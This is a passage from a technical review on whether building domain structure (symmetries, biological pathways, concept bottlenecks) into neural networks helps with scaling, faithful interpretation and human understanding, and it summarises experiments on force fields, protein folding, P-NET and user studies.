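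The team rotated each molecule and compared the new predicted forces with the original prediction rotated the same way. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so the agreement was close but not exact. In another test, they gave the atoms an order, which has no physical meaning. Shuffling that order changed the predicted energy by less than 5% of the model's ordinary error.

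The network also learned something like the distance cutoff that other designers set by hand. In the early layers, the attention between two atoms fell off roughly as 1/r², where r is the distance between them, and dropped away at about 6 to 12 ångströms, the usual range for hand-picked cutoffs. In later layers it fell off more like 1/r, and isolated atoms drew on atoms further away. A fixed cutoff cannot adapt like that, and Sutton would hope for this kind of finding.

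Electrostatic forces and energies follow the same two powers of distance, but this resemblance alone is weak evidence that the network has learned electrostatics, because an attention score measures how heavily a layer weights information from another atom, not a force. Kreiman and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test, in which they gave molecules artificial energies that depended on 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴ and trained a separate network on each version. The power they recovered from the attention scores was higher when the true power was higher. It was far from the true value with little data and small models, and came closer as both grew. This supports a connection between attention and interaction strength, at least when the energy is a simple sum over pairs of atoms.

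### What it would take for the general network to win

Learning a symmetry takes data and computation that an equivariant network can use for something else. Whether the general network catches up depends on how fast each improves. As in Guide Labs' fits, the loss often falls as a power of the compute C, the number of arithmetic operations in training:

loss = F × C^(−γ)

The constant F sets the height of the curve, and the exponent γ determines how much each increase in compute helps. Suppose, in some unit of compute, that a structured network's loss is C^(−0.10) and a general network's is 2C^(−0.15). The general network starts with twice the loss but improves faster. The curves meet where C^0.05 = 2, so C = 2²⁰, or about a million.

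| Compute | Structured: C^(−0.10) | General: 2C^(−0.15) | General, equal exponent: 2C^(−0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 10⁴ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10⁶ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10⁸ | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

In the last column the exponents are equal, so the general network's loss remains double the structured network's at every compute budget. The general network needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much compute to reach the same loss, even though only the constants differ. If the structured network had the larger exponent, its lead would grow with compute.

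If Sutton's lesson applies to a symmetry, the general network should have a larger scaling exponent than the structured one, or the structured network's improvement should level off. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) describes a common view that the choice among capable architectures changes only the constant. Both predictions concern measurable quantities.

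### Colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary Transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. They tested both on simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. The networks received the objects' surfaces at two moments and had to predict them at the next. The comparison used 400,000 simulated sequences and compute budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations.

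The fitted exponents were 0.268 for the ordinary Transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with 95% confidence intervals (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267) that largely overlap. The equivariant network's loss was about half the ordinary one's throughout, so equivariance lowered the constant but had no clear effect on the exponent. On the fitted curves, the ordinary network needs about 12 times as much compute to match an equivariant one trained with 10¹⁸ operations.

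If the central estimates are right, the curves would cross near 10²⁷ operations. That is roughly 100 times what the largest language models used when the paper appeared, and 100 million times the largest compute budget in the experiment. But the exponents could also be equal or differ in the other direction, so the data don't show that the curves cross.

The counts are theoretical, and two networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in actual training time. Software and chips suit ordinary Transformers better, so much of the twelvefold advantage could disappear in practice. The ordinary Transformer also used some domain knowledge. Both networks ignored the order of the surface pieces and moved each object as one rigid body, and enforcing rigidity had improved results substantially in early trials.

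### Forces between atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh obtained a very different result with molecules. They trained four kinds of network, all of which pass messages between atoms, to predict energies and forces. They made each network wide enough to fill the memory of a single 40-gigabyte processor and trained it for one pass through 34 million molecules.

| Network | How it handles geometry | Exponent for compute | Drop in loss per tenfold compute |
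|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, no symmetry built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Equivariant, with simple vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Equivariant, with more detailed directional features | 0.403 | 60% |

Here the structure changed the exponent, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of the unconstrained network's loss to eSEN's by about 1.8. The networks ranked in the same order when the researchers measured processor hours instead of counting operations, which partly answers the objection that equivariant software is slow. Allowing finer directional features within eSEN also raised the exponent.

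The size of the effect is puzzling. In one theory of scaling, the exponent depends on the number of independent ways the data can vary. A molecule of 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three of them, so removing rotation should hardly change the exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry must do more than reduce the number of dimensions, and they leave the explanation to future theory.

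Another explanation is that the networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC carries only distances and angles between its layers, with no directional features, yet it has a larger exponent than EGNN, which does carry vectors. Its messages depend on up to four atoms at once, and that may matter as much as how the network handles rotation. The unconstrained network also got worse as the researchers made it deeper, so it may be a weak competitor. Most importantly, they left out ordinary Transformers, the architecture Sutton's followers would choose, because training became unstable at larger sizes.

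Teaching the unconstrained network the symmetry during training did not close its gap with eSEN. The researchers added a penalty that required the network to predict correctly on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This multiplied the computation per molecule by six and left the exponent for compute unchanged. In a separate test, they trained on only 1% of the molecules, repeated 100 times. The unconstrained network eventually overfitted unless augmentation was used, in which case it improved at the same rate as before, about 0.14, while eSEN's lead kept growing.

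The Transformer trained by Kreiman and colleagues partly addresses the gap in this comparison. It was trained on a subset of 4 million molecules from the same collection, and training succeeded with up to a billion weights. The network first learned to predict energies and forces rounded into bins, then their exact values. With the same number of operations as an eSEN network of only 6 million weights, the billion-weight Transformer reached competitive accuracy and took less time to train.

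That result counts against any claim that a general architecture cannot do this task well. But it compares the two networks at a single compute budget, so it doesn't show how quickly each improves with more compute. Suppose both have a loss of 0.1 at that budget. With ten times the compute, eSEN's loss would fall to 0.040 at the scaling exponent that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured for it. The Transformer's loss could fall to 0.072 if its exponent resembles the unconstrained network's, or to 0.030 if its exponent exceeds eSEN's. Kreiman and colleagues found that the Transformer improves predictably, using models of 5, 30 and 90 million weights to forecast the error of one with 306 million. They did not fit a matching curve for eSEN.

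### Folding proteins with an ordinary Transformer

SimpleFold goes further than AlphaFold 3 by also removing the pair representations and triangle updates. Wang and colleagues at Apple built it from standard Transformer blocks, in six sizes from 100 million to 3 billion weights. The table gives average TM-scores for two sets of test proteins, of which CASP14 is the harder. A TM-score measures how well the overall shape matches, on a scale from 0 to 1. ESMFold is a structured network that, like SimpleFold, gets its sequence information from a language model trained on proteins.

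| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | 0.803 | 0.611 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | 0.837 | 0.720 |

The largest SimpleFold is close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier set and far behind on the harder one. Some of that gap may be unrelated to the architecture, because AlphaFold 2 also searches databases for related proteins and SimpleFold does not. ESMFold is the fairer comparison, and each model scores higher than the other on one of the two sets.

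SimpleFold's training data complicate any claim that it learned folding without domain knowledge. The largest model trained on nearly 9 million structures, of which only about 160,000 came from experiments and the rest were predictions by the earlier programs AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. SimpleFold therefore learned largely from the output of networks that had the specialised layers it omits. The Apple team also randomly rotated the training proteins, supplied typical shapes for each amino acid from a rule-based program, and restricted some of the attention to nearby amino acids. SimpleFold shows that a network can run without specialised layers, and so with less computation, but not that it could have reached the same accuracy if earlier networks had not used them.

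SimpleFold also does not show whether built-in structure changes the constant or the exponent. Accuracy rose with size and data, but Wang and colleagues did not fit exponents or train a structured network with the same compute. The gains from size were uneven. Going from 100 million to 360 million weights raised the CASP14 score by 0.063. Going from 1.6 billion to 3 billion raised it by only 0.008, even with about four times as many protein structures in the training data.

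### The experiment that would settle it

None of these results shows a general network overtaking a structured one as compute grows. The two studies that measured exponents for both kinds favour structure, one through the constant and the other through the exponent. Neither went beyond academic budgets. (Guide Labs' scaling comparison does not bear on this question, because its concept module encodes no symmetry of the domain.)

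The most useful next experiment would train Kreiman and colleagues' Transformer, eSEN and the unconstrained network on the same 34 million molecules at four budgets, each ten times the last. If two scaling exponents differ by 0.26, as those of eSEN and the unconstrained network did, the ratio of the losses changes about sixfold over that range, which would be easy to detect. A difference of 0.03, like the one between the two Transformers in the collision study, would change the ratio by only about a quarter, so the researchers would need repeated runs to distinguish it from chance.

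To compare the designs fairly, researchers would have to tune each one's settings at every size and find its best division of the compute budget between more weights and more data. In the collision experiments, the best use of a tenfold larger budget was twice the weights and five times the data for an ordinary Transformer, but almost five times the weights and twice the data for an equivariant one. Researchers would also need to count the Transformer's first training stage and report hours as well as operations. Testing eSEN without the symmetry but otherwise unchanged would show how much of its exponent comes from symmetry. Finally, they should use the results from the first four budgets to predict the losses at a fifth, larger budget before running it.

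If the Transformer's exponent were near 0.14, the case for building in structure would be strong, at least for molecules. If it were near 0.4, the earlier gap was probably due to a poor unconstrained network. A still larger exponent would support Sutton, and the fitted curves would give the budget at which the general network should start to outperform the structured one. The result would not apply to ordinary language, which has no known comparable symmetry to build in.

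### Reasons for structure that do not depend on scale

A designer may want structure even if general networks win at very large budgets, because many fields will never have 34 million examples. Towell and Shavlik had 106 DNA sequences, and with so few, a restriction that lowers the estimation error can be worth more than a better exponent. Swanepoel and Malan note that outside games, data are often expensive, biased or contain few rare cases. This argument is weaker for symmetries. In their collision experiments, Brehmer and colleagues found that equivariance helped most when data were scarce, but augmentation made the ordinary Transformer equally data-efficient after thousands of passes through the examples. Augmentation is much harder to use for other kinds of knowledge. Rotating a molecule gives a new example with known forces, but a biologist cannot get a new promoter from an old one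 this way.

An average similarity above 0.99 on a test set doesn't guarantee the same result for every molecule, and an unusual one could do worse. The difference between a close approximation and a guarantee shows up in long simulations, as it did for the mass on a spring. Kreiman and colleagues simulated five molecules with a network that predicts forces directly, and the energy drifted significantly. When they retrained their Transformer so that the forces were the slopes of a predicted energy, the energy stayed nearly constant. They had restored the conservation law by imposing part of the structure of a Hamiltonian network. A designer can also improve the symmetry after training by averaging predictions over many rotated copies of the molecule, though each prediction then takes longer.

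A third reason is readability, and the scaling results have little bearing on it. Swanepoel and Malan suggest that explicit domain knowledge can make a model more transparent, but warn that it can also prevent the discovery of valid, unexpected solutions. The molecular Transformer illustrates this tradeoff. Chemists might learn something from its adaptive range of attention, but the team had to search the trained network to find it. With eSEN and other equivariant networks, people know in advance how predictions respond to rotation, but not what the hidden features represent.

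## Whether labelled parts represent what their labels say

Unlike in eSEN, every hidden unit in a visible neural network has a name, which biologists copy from a database of genes and pathways. (A pathway is a group of molecules that work together on one job in the cell, such as repairing DNA.) The designer uses the name to decide which other units to connect to it. In a concept bottleneck, the name determines which labels the unit is trained to match. Researchers disagree about whether choosing a unit's connections or training it on labels makes it carry the information its name suggests, and only that information.

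### Networks copied from a database

DCell, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2018, predicts how yeast cells grow from their genes. *Biology-informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (2026) traces the term "visible neural network" to it. Its hidden units come from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that arranges cell functions from specific to general. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* (2025) gives the rule for such designs: training can change the weight between two units only if the catalogue lists one function under the other, and every other weight stays at zero. Designers usually enforce this with a mask:

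next layer = f((M ⊗ W)h)

where h holds the values of the current layer, W is the table of weights, f is the units' nonlinear function, and M contains a 1 wherever the database lists a relation and a 0 everywhere else.

P-NET, published in 2021 by Elmarakeby and colleagues, applies the idea to prostate cancer. It uses tumour data from 1,013 patients to predict whether the cancer has spread. The network has units for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways, arranged in six layers. Each gene unit receives three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, has extra copies or has lost copies. The pathways come from the Reactome database, and their units lead from specific pathways to broad biological processes.

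After training, a method called DeepLIFT gives each hidden unit an importance score. It compares the unit's value for a patient with its value for a reference input, then calculates how much that difference contributed to the change in the output. If the value is 0.2 for the reference and 0.7 for the patient, and the output rises by 2 for every increase of 1 in that value, the unit's contribution is 1. P-NET also scales down the scores of units with many direct connections. Biologists read the highest-scoring units as the genes and pathways that matter most for the spread of the cancer.

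Supporters believe that such units track real biology. *Using interpretable deep learning to model cancer dependencies* (2021) claims that the hidden layers of its network, BioVNN, can represent actual signalling pathways, whereas those of randomly grouped networks cannot. One of its tests checks whether the units for pathways containing a certain gene take different values in cells that need that gene to survive and cells that don't. This is weak evidence, because any unit that helps produce a prediction should differ between cells with different predictions, whatever it represents. P-NET's developers confirmed in the laboratory that one high-scoring gene, MDM4, plays a role in prostate cancer. That supports the score for MDM4, but it doesn't test whether the pathway units above it measure the activity of their pathways.

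### The same wiring with different contents

A small example shows how two networks can share their labels, connections and outputs and still disagree about the pathways. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 if a gene is damaged and 0 if it is not. The database lists gene 1 under DNA repair, gene 3 under cell death and gene 2 under both. The risk to be predicted is the number of damaged genes. One network that obeys the database computes

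repair = x₁ + x₂, death = x₃, risk = repair + death

and another computes

repair = x₁, death = x₂ + x₃, risk = repair + death

For a patient with damage only to gene 2, both networks give the correct risk of 1, but the first attributes it entirely to DNA repair and the second entirely to cell death. Training could also divide gene 2's effect between the pathways in any other proportion, because the loss depends only on the risk.

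*The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* (2026) tested for this problem under ideal conditions. A teacher network generated noiseless data, and student networks with exactly the same sparse wiring learned from them. The students could reproduce the teacher's outputs perfectly while failing to recover its gene-to-pathway weights or the activity of its pathway units. This happened in classification, regression and survival prediction, and with different depths and biological structures. Some of these differences are harmless, such as when a pathway unit's values are doubled and its outgoing weight is halved. But when a shared gene moves from one pathway to another, as in the example, a biologist would draw a different conclusion.

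More data from the same teacher would not remove the ambiguity. A designer has to add something that favours one solution, such as measurements of the pathways themselves.

Training seems to preserve some of the biology. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, added 100 false connections to networks of signals inside cells and checked whether training shrank them. They trained 50 networks for each combination of three data sets and three strengths of a penalty on large weights. In seven of the nine combinations, the false connections ended up smaller than those from the database. Both exceptions came from the larger of the two experimental data sets, and one used the penalty that gave the best predictions on those data, so a designer who chose the penalty by accuracy alone would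 have picked a setting where the false connections did not end up smaller.

These results fit the teacher–student experiment. Shrinking a connection that does nothing useful is easier than dividing a useful gene's contribution correctly between two pathways. On simulated data, where the correct weights were known, networks that shrank false connections more also tended to recover the correct weights better, but the correlation was weak (0.38 in magnitude).

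### Retraining P-NET

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, examined how far P-NET's importance scores depend on things other than cancer. They reproduced the published network, then retrained it 50 times on the same data with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights. All versions predicted about equally well. Many units kept similar scores, but a significant number did not. In layers 5 and 6, the most important unit of the published network ranked second in the retrained ones.

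The instability was much worse in DTox, a visible network that predicts whether chemical compounds are toxic. The correlation of the scores between retrained versions ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, and at −0.98 two networks rank the units in nearly opposite order. Esser-Skala and Fortelny used DTox's example data, which has only 500 training compounds, so a larger set might give more stable scores.

Even if every retrained network gave the same scores, the agreement could come from the wiring. To isolate this effect, researchers gave P-NET artificial data in which every gene was mutated and had extra copies in all samples from cancers that had spread, and was normal in all other samples. Each gene then predicted the outcome perfectly, so no gene or pathway should have scored higher than another. The scores still differed clearly between units, and the differences recurred across the retrained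 networks. With the real data, the top units scored far above this background, but many lower-ranked units did not.

In another control, Esser-Skala and Fortelny kept the real genetic data and assigned the outcomes at random. The networks could no longer predict the outcome for new patients, but the importance scores were again reproducible and about as large as with the real outcomes.

| What P-NET learned from | Could it predict new cases? | Correlation with the original scores |
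|---|---|---|
| Equally informative inputs | Almost perfectly | 0.25 |
| Real inputs, shuffled outcomes | No better than chance | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.48 means that scores from networks with nothing to learn about cancer account for about 23% of the variation in the real scores. Adebayo and colleagues found the same kind of failure in saliency maps, although the scores here belong to named units.

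The bias comes from uneven connections. A pathway unit that receives signals from 500 genes, directly or through other units, has more chances to pick up something useful than one that receives signals from five. P-NET's correction counts only a unit's direct neighbours, but the scores were more strongly related to the number of units that can reach it by any route. Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, had already described such unevenness in their own network, where many shortcuts placed some units much closer to the inputs than others.

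Esser-Skala and Fortelny correct the scores by averaging each unit's score over the retrained networks and subtracting its average score under shuffled outcomes. After this correction, AR, which encodes the receptor through which male hormones drive prostate cancer, kept a strongly positive score, while TP53, a gene with many functions and connections, received a negative one. TP53 may still be relevant to prostate cancer, but its high score in P-NET was not evidence that it is.

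They also trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. Correlations between the scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. The corrected scores are more specific to each cancer, as expected if the wiring had produced much of the similarity. Noise could explain part of the drop, because the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either, but averaging over 51 networks limits this effect. Nobody knows how similar the correct scores for two cancers should be.

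Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biology-inspired models. Only BIOS's developers had trained their model repeatedly, and only DTox's developers had rigorously compared their model's interpretations with those from shuffled outcomes. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained DTox repeatedly, its scores still varied greatly.

Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, reviewed 86 papers and found that practice still varied widely. Fifty-four papers compared a visible network with a neural network that had no biological structure, but only 22 compared it with another biologically informed design. Some developers have begun to address robustness. DeepBINN's developers, for example, rank pathways by how they perform over repeated training runs, which deals with random variation but not with a bias that recurs in every run. Selby and colleagues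 conclude that no study has definitively shown that the units' activity reflects both the data and the built-in biology.

### Real pathways against random ones

If the biological content of the wiring matters, replacing the real pathways with random groups of genes should make a network worse. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues tested this on 15 published models in *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025). They shuffled which genes or pathways were connected but kept the number of connections per unit, so the random networks were just as sparse. They trained each version 20 times on different splits of the data.

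| Model | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PathGNN | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| DeepKEGG | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the C-index is a similar measure for survival times. R² is the share of the variation that the model predicts. For P-NET, the range covers three ways of randomising the connections. The random versions of DeepKEGG, PathDNN and MPVNN did significantly better than the real ones, though by small margins. The other 12 models showed no significant difference. The random networks used training settings chosen for the real pathways, which should have favoured the real networks.

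*Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects in inflammatory bowel disease* (2023) compared real and random connections in a network for predicting bowel disease and found no advantage for the real ones. Incomplete databases are a likely reason, since only a third of the genes in the data could be linked to a pathway.

Other teams have found that the biology helps. According to Selby and colleagues, Pedersen and colleagues reproduced P-NET and saw a clear drop in performance with random connections. This conflicts with the result in the table, possibly because the two teams randomised the network differently. *DeePathNet* (2024) reports that its model identified breast cancer subtypes better than a control with altered pathways, but performed similarly to the control on the other two tasks.

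Two papers also found that real biological knowledge works better than random substitutes, although neither tested the connections of a visible network like P-NET. *Gene Ontology-Guided Hierarchical Spatial Gene Expression Prediction from Histopathology Images* (2026) predicts gene activity from images of tissue, and uses the Gene Ontology to group the genes into training targets. The real hierarchy beat a random one of the same shape by 0.027 on a correlation measure. *Knowledge-guided learning with curated prior genetic biomarkers for robust model interpretation* (2026) replaced a curated set of cancer genes with random genes, which made survival predictions worse. With one type of network, for example, the C-index for liver cancer fell from 0.653 to 0.638. Knowing which genes matter can evidently help even when knowing their groupings does not. The comparison of 15 models is the broadest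 evidence on visible networks, and it suggests that sparse connections produce most of the gain in accuracy.

Accuracy alone does not show what the labelled units represent, because a network with real pathways could predict no better than one with random pathways and still have units that biologists can interpret. Caranzano and colleagues compared interpretations in four of the models and again found little difference. With real pathways, 21 of the 100 most important features in DeepKEGG were known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 with random pathways. Both versions of PINNet gave significantly more importance to genes associated with Alzheimer's disease. Feature rankings under real and random pathways had a correlation of 0.56 in BINN and 0.4 in PASNet.

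These comparisons concern the inputs, which keep their correct names in both versions. They show that people don't need real pathways to find disease genes with such a network, but not whether a unit named "DNA repair" measures DNA repair, since the random version has no such unit. The correlations also lack a baseline, such as the correlation between two networks with the same real pathways and different seeds. If that were only 0.6, then 0.56 would mean that the pathways hardly affect the ranking, but if it were 0.95, then 0.56 would mean that they affect it a great deal.

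### Concept leakage

In a concept bottleneck, each unit has a target, so people can compare its values with known labels. A unit can pass this check and still carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call concept leakage.

Suppose a network has to distinguish two equally common bird species, and its only concept is "yellow wings", which both species have. A yes or no answer would give it only chance accuracy. But the concept unit outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other, both count as a correct "yes", and the rest of the network can tell the species apart by checking whether the number is above 0.85.

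Training both parts together rewards this. With cross-entropy loss, the concept error is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 for one species and −ln 0.8 = 0.22 for the other, so the average is only 0.06 higher than if the output were 0.9 for both. Meanwhile, the error in the answer can fall from 0.69, its value when the model guesses between two species, to nearly zero. If the two errors count equally, the total can fall by about 0.6.

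Leakage also undermines corrections. If a birdwatcher sees yellow wings on the second species and replaces the 0.8 with 1, the correction is accurate but changes a right answer into a wrong one.

Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that training the two parts separately does not fully prevent leakage. A concept detector's confidence depends on other features of the picture, and the second part can learn to use that extra information. In one test, estimates of whether a handwritten digit was a 4 or a 5 helped a network tell odd from even among digits that were neither.

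In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues used post-hoc attribution to examine which parts of an image the concepts depend on. A unit for wing colour, for example, should depend on the wing, but they found that concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The finding is plausible because a network can recognise the species from any part of the bird and infer its wing colour from that. But attribution maps can mislead people even about ordinary classifiers, so the finding is weaker evidence than a direct test, such as recolouring the wing and checking whether the unit's output changes.

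The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In the bird example this stops the leak, but accuracy drops to 50%, which shows that the concept list was inadequate. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi and colleagues, 2022) combines yes-or-no concepts with a side channel for the missing information, and lets the prediction of one concept depend on the others. The side channel keeps the extra information out of the named concepts, but that information remains unlabelled. Barbiero and colleagues' isolated residual is a more recent attempt to separate such information from the named concepts.

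Parisini and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed measuring leakage directly. One score measures the extra information a concept carries about the answer, and another measures the information it carries about other concepts. These measures would also suit the named concepts in Steerling-8B.

### Controls for a labelled architecture

A developer who wants people to trust the labels can run most of the necessary controls on a computer:

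| Control | What would count against the labels |
|---|---|
| Retrain many times with different seeds | Important units change from run to run |
| Shuffle the outcomes, or make all inputs equally informative | Units keep their high scores |
| Rewire at random, keeping each unit's number of connections | Units in the same positions score equally well with unrelated genes |
| Learn from a teacher network with known contents | Outputs match but pathway values do not |
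| Hold the true concept fixed and see whether the unit's value still predicts the answer | It does, so the concept leaks |
| Change the named feature alone in the input | The unit does not respond, or unrelated changes move it as much |

The choice of random comparison can decide the result. *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* (2026) looked for biological structure inside general networks trained on cell data, using a series of increasingly strict comparisons, and found this choice among the most consequential in the study. Shuffling all the connections is a weak test because real biological networks have a few highly connected genes, which a fully shuffled network may lack. Rewiring the network while preserving each gene's number of connections is a stricter test. For networks like P-NET, researchers should apply this stricter test to the pathway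 units' scores as well as to accuracy and input genes.

The most direct way to check whether a unit represents the pathway it is named after is in a laboratory. The network is trained on patients' outcomes, without measurements of how active each pathway was. Researchers could measure that activity in some of the samples, keep the measurements out of training, and compare them with the unit's values. They could also block the pathway in living cells, feed the resulting data to the network, and check whether the unit named after that pathway changes more than the others.

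## Whether structured networks help people understand

Researchers have to test separately whether people understand a network and whether they learn something true about the world from it. People can show that they understand a network by predicting its outputs and noticing its mistakes. But a person can understand a model that is wrong about the world, and a physicist can extract a correct law from a network without following the rest of its arithmetic. Laboratory tests of the network's parts don't settle whether it helps people understand the world either. Such a test might confirm that a unit named "DNA repair" tracks DNA repair, but it would not show that the unit helps biologists understand cancer better.

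### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up an amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some people saw these amounts, while others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers arranged for nearly every prediction to be the same in all versions, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model. The simplest concept bottlenecks end in the same kind of weighted sum, and although the sum is not itself a deep network, it is the step that people should find easiest to read.

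The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 assigned to each of the four versions and 250 given no model. Before seeing each prediction, people guessed what it would be. Those who saw the amounts in the two-feature model guessed best. In a pilot for a later experiment, participants shown this model seemed to have learned how the model set prices, because their own first estimates came close to predictions they had not yet seen.

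Yet they did not follow the model more closely than people who had the hidden eight-feature version. Following it more closely would have helped, since the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments. The researchers had recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference.

The model also made a mistake that participants could have caught. It added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms of a one-bedroom apartment, which few buyers would pay. People who saw the amounts stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the amounts disappeared. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, except among those who were also warned that the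 apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distract people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight amounts were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices, which fits this explanation.

These results count against showing everyone the inside of a model by default. But the researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment because they could see the large amount for bathrooms, and they note that such a case would have been harder to find in a black box. The doctors who noticed the wrong asthma term in the pneumonia model could also see the model's terms. Readable parts may help someone who examines a model in advance more than someone who uses it one case at a time.

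### Heat maps and prototypes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared the built-in explanations of three image classifiers, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with a post-hoc one in 19 studies of 50 people each. The post-hoc method was GradCAM, the saliency map that changed as it should when researchers randomised a network's weights. BagNet scores small regions of a picture separately and adds up the scores, so its heat map shows its actual computation. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare regions of the picture with prototypes, which are patches of training images. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities, and ProtoTree uses them to choose branches in a decision tree.

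In the main task, people saw a photograph of a bird and four possible answers, each with an explanation but no species name, and had to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In another task, they saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right.

| Method | Picked the correct answer when the network was right (%) | Picked it when the network was wrong (%) | Believed a wrong prediction (%) |
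|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (post-hoc heat map) | 71.2 | 26.4 | 67.2 |
| BagNet (built-in heat map) | 45.6 | 32.0 | 57.6 |
| ProtoPNet (built-in prototypes) | 54.5 | – | 53.6 |
| ProtoTree (built-in prototypes) | 33.8 | – | 62.8 |

When the network was right, people did best with GradCAM. When it was wrong, which is when people most need explanations, they did little better than guessing with either kind of heat map. With each of the four methods, they believed more than half of the wrong predictions.

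BagNet's result shows that an explanation can be faithful and still hard to use. BagNet's answer is the one whose map has the highest total, so people only had to find the map with the most red. They identified BagNet's answer in 50% of the cases where it was right and 30% of the cases where it was wrong. The maps for the leading candidates look much alike, and people can't add up their totals by eye.

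Another problem with the prototypes was that people's ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's similarity scores. The participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the tree's logic was probably not what confused them.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which vary greatly from person to person, hides the similarity scores, and does not present the prototypes as the networks use them. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in their pilot studies found the full ones overwhelming. For example, ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, but participants made only the last two decisions. The study therefore cannot show what a patient bird expert would learn from the full explanation, but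 the need to simplify suggests that most people would not work through all of it.

On average, participants still preferred a model with explanations unless one without them was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. A preference for a readable model is therefore weak evidence that people understand it.

Neither team tested a network derived from a theory of its domain, or tested people who know such a theory. A direct test would give some biologists a network with pathway units and others an ordinary network with post-hoc explanations, then ask both groups to predict how the output changes when a gene is damaged. Because P-NET's importance scores changed with retraining, the test should use several trained copies of each network.

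### Equations from a network of particles

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, tried to learn about the world from a structured network. They simulated particles that attract or repel each other and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. One part of the network computes a message, a list of numbers, for every pair of particles. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and a second part turns the total into an acceleration:

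message from j to i = φ(particle i, particle j)
acceleration of i = ψ(particle i, sum of messages to i)

Physicists calculate motion in the same way, by adding up the forces on a particle and dividing by its mass. But the network is trained only to predict accelerations correctly, so its messages don't have to represent forces. With 100 numbers per message, it can encode the same information in other ways. Cranmer and colleagues therefore limited each message to as many numbers as the space has dimensions. In another version they kept all 100 but penalised large values, which pushes most of them to zero. The table shows how well a weighted sum of the true force components matched the most active message numbers in two dimensions, with 1 for a perfect match.

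| Simulated force | 100 numbers | 2 numbers | 100 numbers with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attraction falling as 1/r² | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Electric charges | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

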